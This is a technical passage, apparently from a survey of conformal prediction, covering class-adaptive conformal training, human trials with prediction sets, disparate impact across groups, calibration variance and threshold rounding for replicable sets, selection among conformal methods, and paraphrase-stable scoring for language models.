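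ConfTr weights the size penalty equally for all labels, so common labels can dominate training. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gives each label its own weight. After each pass through the training data, the weight rises for labels whose sets exceed the target size on validation data and falls for the others. The table shows average set sizes at 90% coverage with the least-ambiguous score. In the unbalanced versions, some labels have far fewer training examples than others.

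| Training method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, unbalanced | ImageNet | ImageNet, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.41 | 8.30 | 5.87 | 9.25 |
| ConfTr (2022) | 4.76 | 7.84 | 5.45 | 6.60 |
| Learned threshold (2025) | 2.81 | 4.21 | 5.00 | 5.78 |
| Weight per label (2026) | 2.56 | 3.03 | 4.99 | 4.99 |

The new method helps most when the labels are unbalanced. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100 images, it also reduced the average gap between each label's coverage and the target from 6.9 to 4.5 percentage points. On balanced ImageNet, it performed about the same as the 2025 method, which gave smaller sets when APS was the score (4.56 labels against 5.01).

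The prediction sets in these experiments are surprisingly large in absolute terms. Even simple classifiers recognise well over 90% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, so one label per picture should be enough for 90% coverage. Yet Marani and colleagues report an average of 2.96 labels per set with ordinary training and 2.14 with their own method. Their best ImageNet result is about five labels at 90% coverage, while Wang and colleagues needed 2.27 at 95% with a ready-made network. The comparisons between training methods may well be sound, but someone with a choice of classifiers should probably look for a more accurate one first.

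Higher coverage also requires larger sets. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100 pictures, raising the coverage target from 90% to 99% increased the new method's average set size from 3 labels to 12.

### Experiments with human decision makers

Size measures are only a stand-in for what people can do with the sets. Cresswell and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with three tasks. Participants identified household objects shown for 0.22 seconds, judged the sentiment of Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences into types such as politician or sports team. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw conformal sets made with RAPS. The researchers set the conformal coverage target to match the coverage of the top-3 sets. Participants knew the coverage and could choose any label, including one outside the set.

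On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given top-3 sets, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of the participants' scores. Compared with people given no help, the gain was 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. On the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 sets, although the conformal sets contained the right answer slightly less often. The effect on speed was inconsistent.

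Most of the benefit came from single-label sets. In an additional test on the Reddit comments, the researchers used a worse-tuned version of RAPS. The average set size rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. For sets of the same size, people did about equally well with both versions, but the worse version produced fewer single-label sets. This supports scores designed to produce such sets, although Wang and colleagues did not test theirs on people.

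No group in the trial saw only the top label, so the trial doesn't show that a prediction set is better than a single suggestion. On the Reddit comments, the model's top label was right 67.2% of the time, and people with conformal sets would have done better by always accepting it. The same was true for the names in Wikipedia sentences. On the household objects, people beat the model even without help, and its help tended to lower their accuracy on objects that it recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

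Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez asked whether people should be free to choose a label outside the prediction set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Participants had to choose from the prediction set in the strict version, but could also select "Other" and then pick any label in the lenient version. The strict version led to higher accuracy at every competitive coverage level.

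This result is surprising because a forced choice is certain to be wrong whenever a non-empty set leaves out the true label. Apparently, people who overruled the set lost more accuracy than they gained. The forced choice also affects which coverage target is best, because raising coverage makes the sets larger and the choices harder, but lowering it makes the sets omit the true label more often. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore search for the level at which people are most accurate, instead of fixing it at 90% or 95%. To search faster, they assume that someone who finds the right label in a large set would also have found it in a smaller set that contains it, so one answer gives information about many coverage levels.

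Restricting people to the labels in a prediction set can lead them to make mistakes they wouldn't have made alone, and average accuracy doesn't show this. A doctor might reasonably object to a system that is better on average if it excludes her correct diagnosis. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harm if a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. They show how to keep the rate of such cases below a chosen limit, and find that reducing harm also reduces accuracy.

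*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) proves that other sets can make people more accurate than conformal sets do. It also proves that finding the best sets is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Other sets can do better partly because conformal sets ignore which labels people confuse. If people often mistake shirts for coats but never for sandals, leaving out "coat" helps them more than leaving out "sandal", even if "coat" is the more likely of the two. The paper's simpler search found nearly optimal sets in simulations.

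The same idea works for a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. An AI agent scored the possible actions, and every score except the best received a small random boost. Players could then choose only actions that scored within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This is close to the fixed-margin rule and has no coverage guarantee. At the best setting, players did about 30% better than players without support and over 2% better than the agent alone. The gain over the agent matters more, because it shows that the players added something the agent lacked.

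### Unequal benefits for different groups

Prediction sets can help people more with some groups of cases than with others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran a second trial in which 600 participants guessed occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. One group of participants had no help, and the others saw ordinary conformal sets, sets calibrated separately for each age group or gender, or sets from a method that fixes the average size.

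For the photographs, separate calibration cut the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points. But it also raised the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels, because the harder groups needed larger sets. With separate calibration, the odds of a correct answer were 37% higher than without help for photographs of younger people, and 9% lower for photographs of older people.

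The table shows how much more the sets improved those odds for the group that benefited most than for the group that benefited least.

| Task | Ordinary conformal sets | Calibrated by group | Fixed average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 11% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 34% |
| Voice recordings | 1% | 28% | 2% |

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead of equal coverage. The case against equal coverage is fairly strong, since separate calibration widened the gap on all three tasks. However, many of the figures for individual groups are not statistically significant. The case for equal sizes is weaker, because on the biographies the method with a fixed average size gave men and women almost exactly the same average size, but the gap in benefit was 34%.

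In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with language models in place of people, which let them test five conformal methods on four data sets. More equal set sizes went with more equal benefits on all four, while more equal coverage went with less equal benefits. Liu and colleagues favour calibrating by clusters of similar labels rather than by group. On the three tasks with human data, separate calibration produced larger gaps with language models, as it had with people, but the sizes of the gaps differed greatly. For voice recordings, the gap was 79% with a language model and 28% with people. For biographies, the two methods gave similar gaps of 8.1% and 6.9% with a language model, compared with 33% and 12% with people. Liu and colleagues present the use of language models as a cheap first test, not a replacement for human trials.

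These findings complicate the earlier advice to calibrate groups separately, but don't overturn it. Participants in the trial could choose labels outside the set, so low coverage did not limit them. If people must choose from the set, as in the strict system, coverage caps the accuracy they can reach. In a group with 50% coverage and no empty sets, they could get at most half of the cases right, however small the sets were.

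### When someone has to act

A doctor who receives a set of six diagnoses still has to choose a treatment, but the size of the set can show that the case needs more time or another test. In the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people without any help were slower and less accurate on the cases with large conformal sets, so set size reflects difficulty for humans. A large set can also be enough for some decisions. If all six diagnoses call for the same treatment, the doctor doesn't need to know which one is right.

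A more serious problem is that a set leaves out information the decision needs. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a decision maker to use a conformal set is underdefined, whereas decision theory gives a clear rule for using calibrated probabilities. Suppose that missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of melanoma is above about 2%. The set {mole, melanoma} doesn't show whether that probability is 5% or 50%. The set {mole} may exclude melanoma even when its probability is 5%, which is high enough to justify a biopsy.

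A separate, stricter coverage target for melanoma would reduce the problem, and one can display the probabilities next to the set. But it is also hard to guarantee that probabilities are well calibrated for each patient, and the coverage guarantee holds even when the probabilities are poor. Where the classifier alone is more accurate than people using its sets, as with the Reddit comments, involving a person would need a reason other than average accuracy, such as accountability for the decision or knowledge of the case that the classifier lacks.

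## How much conformal sets change with the calibration data

Users of conformal prediction usually calibrate once, with the labelled examples they have. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples they might have had. Even with the same trained classifier, one sample can give a threshold that covers 94% of future cases and another a threshold that covers only 85%. The earlier comparisons, by contrast, changed the training data by removing an example.

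### The coverage of a single calibration

The realized coverage of a threshold is the share of future cases for which its sets contain the true label. In split conformal prediction, realized coverage has the same distribution for every classifier, as long as the examples are independent draws and the nonconformity scores have no ties:

$$F(\hat q) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

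As before, $\hat q$ is the threshold computed from $n$ calibration examples. The realized coverage, $F(\hat q)$, is the probability that a new example's true label has a score of at most $\hat q$.

We can derive this law by replacing each calibration score with its percentile in the whole population. This gives $n$ random points between 0 and 1, which cut the interval into $n+1$ gaps with the same average length. The realized coverage is the total length of the first $k$ gaps. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the total length of the first 90 of 100 gaps, which is 0.9 on average but varies from sample to sample.

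If $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ is a whole number, the variance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{0.09/101} \approx 0.03$ with 99 calibration examples and $\sqrt{0.09/1001} \approx 0.01$ with 999. The law also gives the probability of an unlucky calibration:

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 88% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
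|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0 points | 24% | 6% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | 2% | practically zero |
| 9,999 | 0.3 points | practically zero | practically zero |

The marginal guarantee is 90% in every row. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) says it controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration sample occurs. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) adds that realized coverage is fixed after calibration. A shop with an unlucky threshold therefore has low coverage on later pictures until it recalibrates.

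Balinsky and Balinsky (2025) note in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* that the standard guarantee typically requires a fresh calibration set for each new prediction. They use a different form of conformal prediction with an added safety margin, so that one calibration set can be reused for multiple predictions and still give the desired coverage with high probability. A simpler remedy is to choose a higher rank for the threshold. With 99 calibration examples, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage in about 97% of calibrations, but it makes the sets larger because average coverage rises to 95%.

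Measuring coverage on test data adds more noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the distribution of the measured coverage, and *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) uses an exact result of this kind to recommend calibration sample sizes. With 99 calibration examples and 100 test examples, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points, so a single measurement of 85% does not indicate that anything has gone wrong.

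### Coverage, average size and individual sets

The realized coverage, the average set size and the set for a particular input can all change from one calibration to the next, but they need not change together. For the doubtful garment, "shirt" had a nonconformity score of 0.54 and "T-shirt/top" a score of 0.59. A threshold of 0.62 includes both labels in the set, while a threshold of 0.57 includes only "shirt". A clear ankle boot gets the same set at either threshold. If few pictures have a label that scores between 0.57 and 0.62, the two thresholds will give nearly the same coverage and average set size, even though they give different sets for this garment.

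*Replicable Conformal Prediction* used simulated data that resemble ImageNet, with 1,000 labels and 25,000 calibration examples. Realized coverage had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, yet two independent calibrations with the APS score gave the same set for only 49% of the inputs. Part of the disagreement came from the random draw in APS, which was easy to remove by using the same draw for each input in both calibrations. This raised agreement to 61%.

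### Why two analysts never get the same classifier

The paper examines whether two analysts can end up with the identical classifier. For example, two hospitals may each calibrate a shared diagnostic model on their own patients, or a regulator may repeat a vendor's calibration during an audit. With ordinary split conformal prediction and continuous scores, the probability that the two thresholds are identical is zero, because each threshold is one of the analyst's own calibration scores and the two sets of scores are drawn independently.

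The practical difference can be small. The Beta law implies that the two classifiers disagree about whether to include the true label for an average of 3.4% of inputs with 99 calibration examples, and 1.1% with 999. This much disagreement may be acceptable if the analysts only want similar coverage. Getting an identical classifier matters more when someone has to certify, store or compare the classifier itself.

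No useful method can guarantee exact agreement. Suppose the analysts share no random numbers, and their method should have coverage between 88% and 92% for every possible distribution of the data. The paper proves that such a method can't also give both analysts the same classifier 95% of the time. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. A method that agrees with itself this often must have one usual output for each distribution. Two nearly identical distributions produce nearly the same data, so they must share that output.
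2. A chain of tiny changes connects any distribution to any other. The usual output is therefore the same classifier for all of them.
3. No fixed classifier has roughly 90% coverage for every distribution. If its sets for certain ankle-boot pictures include "dress", it has 100% coverage in a world that contains only such pictures, all labelled "dress". If its sets practically never include any label, it has zero coverage everywhere.

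The upper limit of 92% excludes the trivial method that always reports every label. If both analysts share a random seed, they use the same random numbers and their sets can agree exactly every time. But this requires a method that ignores the data, so its sets are uninformative.

### Rounding the threshold

The paper therefore aims for agreement with probability $1-\rho$, where the user chooses $\rho$. Both analysts round their thresholds up to a common grid with spacing $\beta$. The shared seed supplies an offset $u$, drawn evenly between 0 and $\beta$, which fixes where the grid points lie:

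$$\hat q_{\text{rounded}} = u + \beta \left\lceil \frac{\hat q - u}{\beta} \right\rceil.$$

Suppose the analysts' thresholds are 0.612 and 0.620, and the grid spacing is 0.08. If $u = 0.03$, the grid includes 0.59 and 0.67, and both thresholds become 0.67. If $u = 0.055$, the grid includes 0.615 and 0.695, so 0.612 becomes 0.615 and 0.620 becomes 0.695. The rounded thresholds differ only if a grid point falls between the original ones, which happens with probability $0.008/0.08$, or 10%.

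Rounding up never removes a label from a set, so the coverage guarantee still holds, but the sets get larger. At a threshold of 0.67, they include every label with an estimated probability of at least 0.33, whereas the analysts' own thresholds required at least 0.38 or 0.388. In the unlucky 10% of cases, the thresholds are 0.08 apart, ten times as far as before rounding.

Widening the grid spacing makes the sets agree more often but also makes them larger. Under the rule used in the paper's experiments, one grid step corresponds to about $\sqrt{2\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}/\rho$ in coverage, and rounding up adds half a step on average. With 25,000 calibration examples and $\rho = 0.1$, a step is 2.7 percentage points, so rounding up raises coverage by about 1.3 points on average. With 999 examples, a step is 13 points, but there are only 10 points between 90% coverage and 100%. If the scores are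 evenly spread, about a quarter of roundings would produce sets containing every label.

To guarantee 90% agreement with coverage between 89% and 92%, the paper's formula requires 720,000 calibration examples, even under favourable assumptions about the scores. Tests with a looser tolerance needed only about a fifth of what the formula required. The paper also proves that, for any method that calibrates a threshold, halving $\rho$ or the coverage tolerance roughly quadruples the required number. But the constant in this lower bound is so small that, in the case where the formula requires 720,000 examples, the theorem proves only that more than about 17 are necessary. It therefore leaves open whether a better method could need far less data.

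### What agreement costs on real data

The paper tested rounding on four small language models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in Wikipedia text, and on a classifier for handwritten digits. The table compares ordinary APS sets with rounded ones at $\rho = 0.1$. Calibration used 5,000 examples for the language models and 800 for the digit classifier.

| Model | Same classifier, rounded | Same set for an input, ordinary | Same set for an input, rounded | Average labels, ordinary | Average labels, rounded | Coverage, rounded |
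|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 24% | 86% | 353 | 546 | 92.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 93% | 40% | 97% | 108.5 | 171.6 | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 55% | 93% | 83.7 | 132.8 | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96% | 47% | 92% | 96.8 | 1,165 | 95.4% |
| Digits | 89% | 98% | 88% | 1.08 | 3.65 | 96.3% |

Without rounding, the analysts got the same classifier in 0% to 4% of trials. Matches were possible because the samples came from a limited pool, so the same score could set both thresholds. Rounding raised agreement to about 90% in every case, but average set size rose by more than half for three of the language models and twelvefold for Qwen. Qwen chooses among 152,000 tokens, and a small increase in coverage added more than a thousand very unlikely ones. The RAPS score, which penalizes low-ranked labels, avoided this. With it, Qwen's rounded sets averaged 53 tokens, and the analysts got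 the same classifier in 92% of trials.

For the digits, rounding made the classifiers identical far more often but made them agree less often on individual inputs. Two ordinary calibrations gave the same set for 98% of the digits, and the other sets differed only slightly. After rounding, most pairs of analysts got the same set for every digit. But in a separate run of 60 pairs, the four pairs that disagreed had sets that differed by an average of nine of the ten labels. The average difference over all pairs rose from 0.02 to 0.60 labels per digit. A milder target of $\rho = 0.2$ avoided most of the harm. The classifiers were then identical 81% of the time, the sets averaged 1.12 labels, and agreement on individual digits stayed at 98%. For Llama, rounding made differences rarer but larger, and the average difference rose from 5 to 15 tokens per input.

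On ImageNet, with 25,000 calibration examples, two ordinary calibrations never gave the same classifier. They gave the same set for 65% of the images, or 87% when they shared random draws. Rounding with $\rho = 0.1$ made the classifiers identical 87% of the time and increased the average set size from 4.32 to 5.05 labels. With $\rho = 0.01$, the classifiers were identical 99% of the time, but the sets averaged 13.2 labels.

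Rounding worked worst on heart disease records from hospitals in Cleveland, Budapest, Long Beach and Zurich, which had between 123 and 303 patients each. The analysts calibrated a fixed model with two possible labels on 120 to 200 patients per hospital. With $\rho = 0.3$, Cleveland and Budapest got the same classifier 91% of the time, but largely because most patients received both labels: the sets averaged 1.84 labels in one hospital and 1.89 in the other. The theorem for two analysts also doesn't cover this case, because the hospitals' patient populations differed.

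Averaging thresholds didn't help, although averaging stabilises label scores well. When each analyst averaged the thresholds from ten bootstrap samples of the calibration data, agreement on individual inputs hardly changed. The classifiers were still never identical, because averaged thresholds still vary continuously. Analysts who can't share a seed can instead choose their thresholds from a fixed grid. With enough data, they then all get one of two neighbouring thresholds with high probability. This always happened in the experiments, though on the digits two analysts chose the same threshold only 63% of the time.

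### Choosing the most favourable calibration

A vendor can also cheat by exploiting the spread in realized coverage. If they calibrate 20 times on fresh samples and keep the threshold that gives the smallest sets, that threshold tends to have unusually low coverage. Although each threshold has 90% coverage on average, the lowest of the 20 has an expected coverage of about 84% with 99 calibration examples and about 88% with 999.

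In the paper's test with 5,000 examples per calibration, the lowest of 20 thresholds had 89.2% coverage on average, against 90.0% for a threshold that was not selected this way. The loss is small, but it is hard to prove from one threshold that an analyst picked the lowest, because an honest analyst could have got the same value by chance.

Rounding limits how much a vendor can gain by repeating the calibration, provided the vendor fixes the grid before seeing any data. With $\rho = 0.01$, the probability that 20 calibrations give more than one classifier is at most $19 \times 0.01$, or 19%. This happened in 1.3% of trials, and selection lowered coverage only from 97.97% to 97.93%. With $\rho = 0.1$, the calibrations gave more than one classifier in 31% of trials. The selected threshold still had 91.7% coverage, because rounding up had added more coverage than selection removed.

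### Choosing the smallest of several valid sets

Selecting a conformal method separately for each input can reduce coverage much more. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which a program runs ten methods and reports the smallest set. For every input, one method chosen at random returns an empty set, and the other nine return all the labels. Each method has 90% coverage, as intended, but the reported set is always empty, so its coverage is zero.

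Real methods rarely fail in such a perfectly arranged way, but they can fail for the same reason. A set may be small because the method is confident and correct or because it has left out the true label, and choosing the smaller set favours both cases.

The remedy of Hegazy and colleagues is to limit how strongly the choice depends on the sizes. Imagine a lottery that picks a method without looking at the sets. Its pick misses with probability at most $\alpha$. Now let the sizes influence the choice, but never let a method's probability of selection exceed $e^\eta$ times its probability in the lottery. No miss can then become more than $e^\eta$ times as likely, so

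$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the selected set misses}) \le \alpha e^\eta.$$

With ten methods, an even lottery and $e^\eta = 2$, no method may have more than a 20% chance of being selected. The best rule, which Hegazy and colleagues call MinSE, picks one of the five smallest sets at random. Each method then needs 95% coverage to guarantee 90% for the selected set. In the extreme example, where each method has only 90% coverage, the empty set has a 20% chance of being selected and the miss rate is 20%, equal to the bound, so the bound can't be improved in general. Always selecting the smallest set requires $e^\eta = 10$, and each method then needs 99% coverage.

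This is worthwhile if the methods do well on different inputs, so that the gain from choosing outweighs starting with larger sets. But "stable selection" protects only coverage. Because the choice is random, the same input can get a different set the next time. A weighted majority vote among the methods removes this randomness but doubles the bound on the miss rate.

Another solution is to calibrate after selecting. One part of the calibration data determines which method to use for which kind of input. The other part sets the threshold for the whole procedure, including the selection step. Since the selection rule doesn't depend on this second part, the usual rank argument applies and the individual methods need no extra coverage. In experiments with numerical outcomes, such as house prices and bicycle rentals, this approach gave the shortest prediction intervals. Choosing the method with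 the shortest average interval, without any correction, gave less than 90% coverage on the simulated data but not on the real data, so using one method for all inputs can do little harm to coverage.

### Reducing the variation in set size

With very few calibration examples, the average set size can vary a lot even if nobody selects anything. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, measure this by the variance

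$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat S(X)|\ \big|\ \text{calibration data}\big]\Big).$$

The inner average is over new inputs and the variance is over calibration samples, so differences between easy and hard inputs don't count. Nor do changes in individual sets that cancel out in the average. When a classifier for skin lesions was calibrated on 30 examples, using a score that adapts to the input, its sets averaged 2.32 labels, with a standard deviation of 0.68 between calibrations. With the same model and the same kind of patients, one clinic could easily get sets that average 1.6 labels and another sets that average 3.0.

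The remedy, Stable Conformal Prediction, uses two sources of data that are often easier to get: unlabelled inputs from the same task and labelled examples from a related one. It has four steps:

1. Use the related task to train a model that predicts how nonconformity scores are distributed for a given input.
2. Average its predictions over the unlabelled inputs. This estimates the overall distribution of scores in the new task.
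3. Adjust the model so that this estimate moves towards the scores of the few labelled examples. A setting $\lambda$ determines how strongly the adjusted model has to resemble the original one.
4. Take the threshold from the adjusted estimate.

With $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled examples, the variance of an ordinary conformal method shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Under some technical conditions, the new method reduces this to the order of $1/m + 1/(n(1+\lambda)^2)$. A large $\lambda$ therefore nearly removes the variance due to the small labelled sample, but makes coverage depend on how similar the two tasks are.

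To limit that risk, Min and colleagues choose the largest $\lambda$ that keeps the threshold close to the ordinary one. With 30 labelled examples and their tolerance of two percentage points, the threshold has to stay between the 27th and 28th smallest calibration scores. By the rank argument, average coverage is then at least 27/31, or 87%.

With this safeguard, the improvement is small. On protein-structure data, where the sets are intervals, the standard deviation of their average size fell from 0.53 to 0.49. It fell to 0.37 with the best $\lambda$, but Min and colleagues found that $\lambda$ by looking at the results. Labelling the 1,000 unlabelled examples and calibrating on them would have reduced it to 0.07, so getting more labels is the better first step for anyone who can afford them.

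### Scores that depend on wording or sampling

More calibration data makes the threshold more stable, but a set can also change because the nonconformity score changes. Language models often give different probabilities to the same answers when someone rewords the question. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that two questions with the same meaning can get different prediction sets even if marginal coverage holds.

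The method generates several paraphrases of each question and averages the nonconformity scores of each answer across them. The probabilities come from a small extra network trained on the language model's internal states. If the calibration questions and the new questions go through the same rewording, the scores are exchangeable and the guarantee holds. If only the new questions are reworded versions, the guarantee also requires that paraphrasing a paraphrase give the same mix of wordings as paraphrasing the original. This is plausible only as an approximation, since a second rewording may well drift further from the original.

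On seven multiple-choice tests, the method reduced average set size by a factor of up to two to four compared with using the model's raw probabilities, and coverage generally stayed near the target. But most of this reduction came from the extra network, which needs labelled training data. Training on paraphrases and averaging over them mainly made the sets more stable under rewording.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a test in which language models chose 20 genes from a fixed table of results. For some models, two similar prompts led to lists with almost no genes in common. Repeating either prompt wouldn't have revealed this problem, because each gave nearly the same list every time. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference between the lists may be legitimate.

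In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) had language models extract facts from patient records and counted how often paraphrased instructions changed the answer. Models could be accurate or appear well calibrated and still be sensitive to wording. Stable answers tended to be more confident, but confidence didn't fully predict which answers would change. The researchers also built conformal sets, in some tasks with only 50 calibration examples. With 50 examples, the Beta law gives realized coverage a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so small differences in coverage between models or prompts would mean little.

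In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) use the variation in scores instead of averaging it away. They score each label under many paraphrases, or with many slightly different versions of the model, and record how consistently it ranks near the top. A label that usually scores low but occasionally scores very high then counts as a poor fit.

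They tested it on models that match images with text descriptions, with 95% target coverage. The table shows average set sizes on ImageNet.

| Model | Accuracy | One score | Average of scores | Consistency of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-B/32 | 65.6% | 19.6 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| SigLIP2-SO400M/16 | 75.1% | 10.9 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| MobileCLIP2-S2 | 75.8% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| MobileCLIP2-S4 | 79.5% | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

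Simple averaging accounts for most of the improvement in the weakest model. Neither method makes much difference to the strongest model, because its sets are already small and contain few unstable labels. The sets also varied less between calibrations. With CLIP, an older model, and only 250 calibration examples from CIFAR-100, the sets averaged 11.3 labels, with a spread of 2.3 across random splits of the data. Ranking labels by consistency reduced the average to 7.8 and the spread to 0.7.

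## Whether coverage brings stability, stability brings coverage, and what having both costs

A conformal method can keep its coverage even when its prediction sets change from one calibration to the next. Coverage limits how often two sets contradict each other, but only on average over inputs. Stability alone does not guarantee coverage, although it helps methods that calibrate on their own training data. The bound on contradictions, the two-label comparison and the combined set below are short derivations that do not come from published papers.

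### Neither property guarantees the other

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of clothing pictures correctly. The other 5% are all dresses, which it calls "shirt" if its training set has an even number of examples and "coat" if it has an odd number. Its coverage is 95% with one label per picture. But removing any training example changes its answer for all those dresses, so its selection stability is 1, the worst possible value.

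The example is contrived, but when Soloff and colleagues used the ordinary argmax with averaged networks that classify clothing, the results were also accurate overall and extremely unstable for at least one picture.

Stability does not guarantee coverage. A classifier that always answers "shirt" is perfectly stable but usually wrong, and the most stable sets for the verbal autopsies missed many true causes of death.

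### What coverage implies about contradictions

Let $S$ and $S'$ be two prediction sets for the same input, whose true label is $Y$. If the sets have no label in common, $Y$ can be in at most one of them, so at least one set misses it. The probability of a contradiction is therefore at most the sum of the two miss rates:

$$\mathbb{P}(S \cap S' = \varnothing) \le \mathbb{P}(Y \notin S) + \mathbb{P}(Y \notin S') \le 2\alpha.$$

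If two prediction sets each have 95% coverage, they contradict each other on at most 10% of inputs, even if they come from different methods or aren't independent. Two argmax classifiers reach this limit if each is 95% accurate and they never both get the same input wrong.

The bound also applies to removing an example. A conformal method guarantees coverage with both $n$ and $n-1$ examples, so the sets before and after a random removal are disjoint with probability at most $2\alpha$.

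This probability is an average over data sets, removed examples and new inputs, so a bound on it is much weaker than selection stability. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one input in ten could get a contradictory set after every removal, and all of those inputs could belong to a group that makes up a tenth of the population. By contrast, the ideal bound for bagging with the inflated argmax allows at most 360 contradictory removals out of 60,000 for any clothing picture, even one chosen to cause trouble.

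If the sets had 95% coverage for each input separately, the $2\alpha$ bound would also hold for each input, though still on average over data sets. But Barber and colleagues explain that exact guarantees of that kind are impossible without assumptions about the data.

Contradictions are often much rarer than the bound allows because retrained models tend to make the same mistakes, as the chest X-ray networks did.

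The bound can also reveal poor coverage without labels. Suppose a hospital runs two conformal classifiers on 1,000 new patients and gets disjoint sets for 300 of them. The two classifiers must have missed at least 300 true diagnoses between them, so at least one has no more than 85% coverage on these patients. This holds even if the patients differ from those in the calibration data. Agreement between the sets, however, does not show that either classifier has good coverage.

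### Two labels and two thresholds

With only two labels, the inflated argmax and the least-ambiguous conformal set turn out to be the same kind of rule. The inflated argmax reports a label if its score is less than $\varepsilon/\sqrt 2$ below the other label's score. The scores sum to one, so a label with score $p$ is in the set when $p > (1-p) - \varepsilon/\sqrt 2$, or

$$p > \frac12 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt 2}.$$

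For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the cutoff is 0.482. The least-ambiguous score is one minus the label's probability, so the conformal set contains every label with $p \ge 1 - \hat q$. Both rules compare the probability with a cutoff, but the user sets the first cutoff through $\varepsilon$, while the calibration data determine the second.

The table shows three possible conformal cutoffs for three pictures that show either a shirt or a coat.

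| Scores for shirt and coat | Inflated argmax, cutoff 0.482 | Conformal, cutoff 0.38 | Conformal, cutoff 0.49 | Conformal, cutoff 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.515 and 0.485 | {shirt, coat} | {shirt, coat} | {shirt} | empty |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | {shirt} | {shirt, coat} | {shirt} | empty |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | {shirt} | {shirt} | {shirt} | {shirt} |

The rule with the lower cutoff always gives the larger set. If the conformal cutoff is at most 0.482 both before and after a removal, each conformal set contains the corresponding inflated-argmax set. With bagged scores, the conformal sets then have at least the same selection stability.

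With a conformal cutoff above one half, by contrast, no set can contain both labels, and near-ties get an empty set. An empty set shares no label with any other set, so stability fails even where the top label never changes. With a cutoff of 0.60, moving the scores from 0.61 and 0.39 to 0.59 and 0.41 changes {shirt} to the empty set. Reporting the top label instead of an empty set doesn't restore stability, because every set then contains only the top label, which makes the method the same as ordinary argmax.

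Empty sets arise when the classifier is accurate relative to the coverage target. With two labels, the argmax is right when the true label's probability is above one half. The conformal cutoff is therefore above one half exactly when the argmax is right on at least $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ of the $n$ calibration examples. With a less accurate classifier, the set usually contains both labels when their probabilities are nearly equal.

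With three or more labels, both rules still add labels in order of their scores, so one set always contains the other for a given input. But which set is larger can vary between inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a conformal cutoff of 0.38, scores of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 give one label under the inflated argmax and two in the conformal set. Scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give three labels under the inflated argmax and none in the conformal set.

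### Combining the two sets

Someone who wants both guarantees can report every label that is in either set. With the 60,000 clothing pictures, the procedure would be:

1. Train the bagged networks on 50,000 pictures and average their scores.
2. Use the other 10,000 pictures to calibrate a conformal threshold for the averaged scores.
3. For a new picture, compute the conformal set and the inflated-argmax set from the same averaged scores.
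4. Report their union.

The union contains the conformal set, so its coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. It also contains the inflated-argmax set, so removing a training picture can make the old and new unions disjoint only if the old and new inflated-argmax sets are disjoint. Removing a calibration picture doesn't change the inflated-argmax set, which is never empty, so the old and new unions still share a label. As before, at most 360 of the 60,000 possible removals can produce a contradiction.

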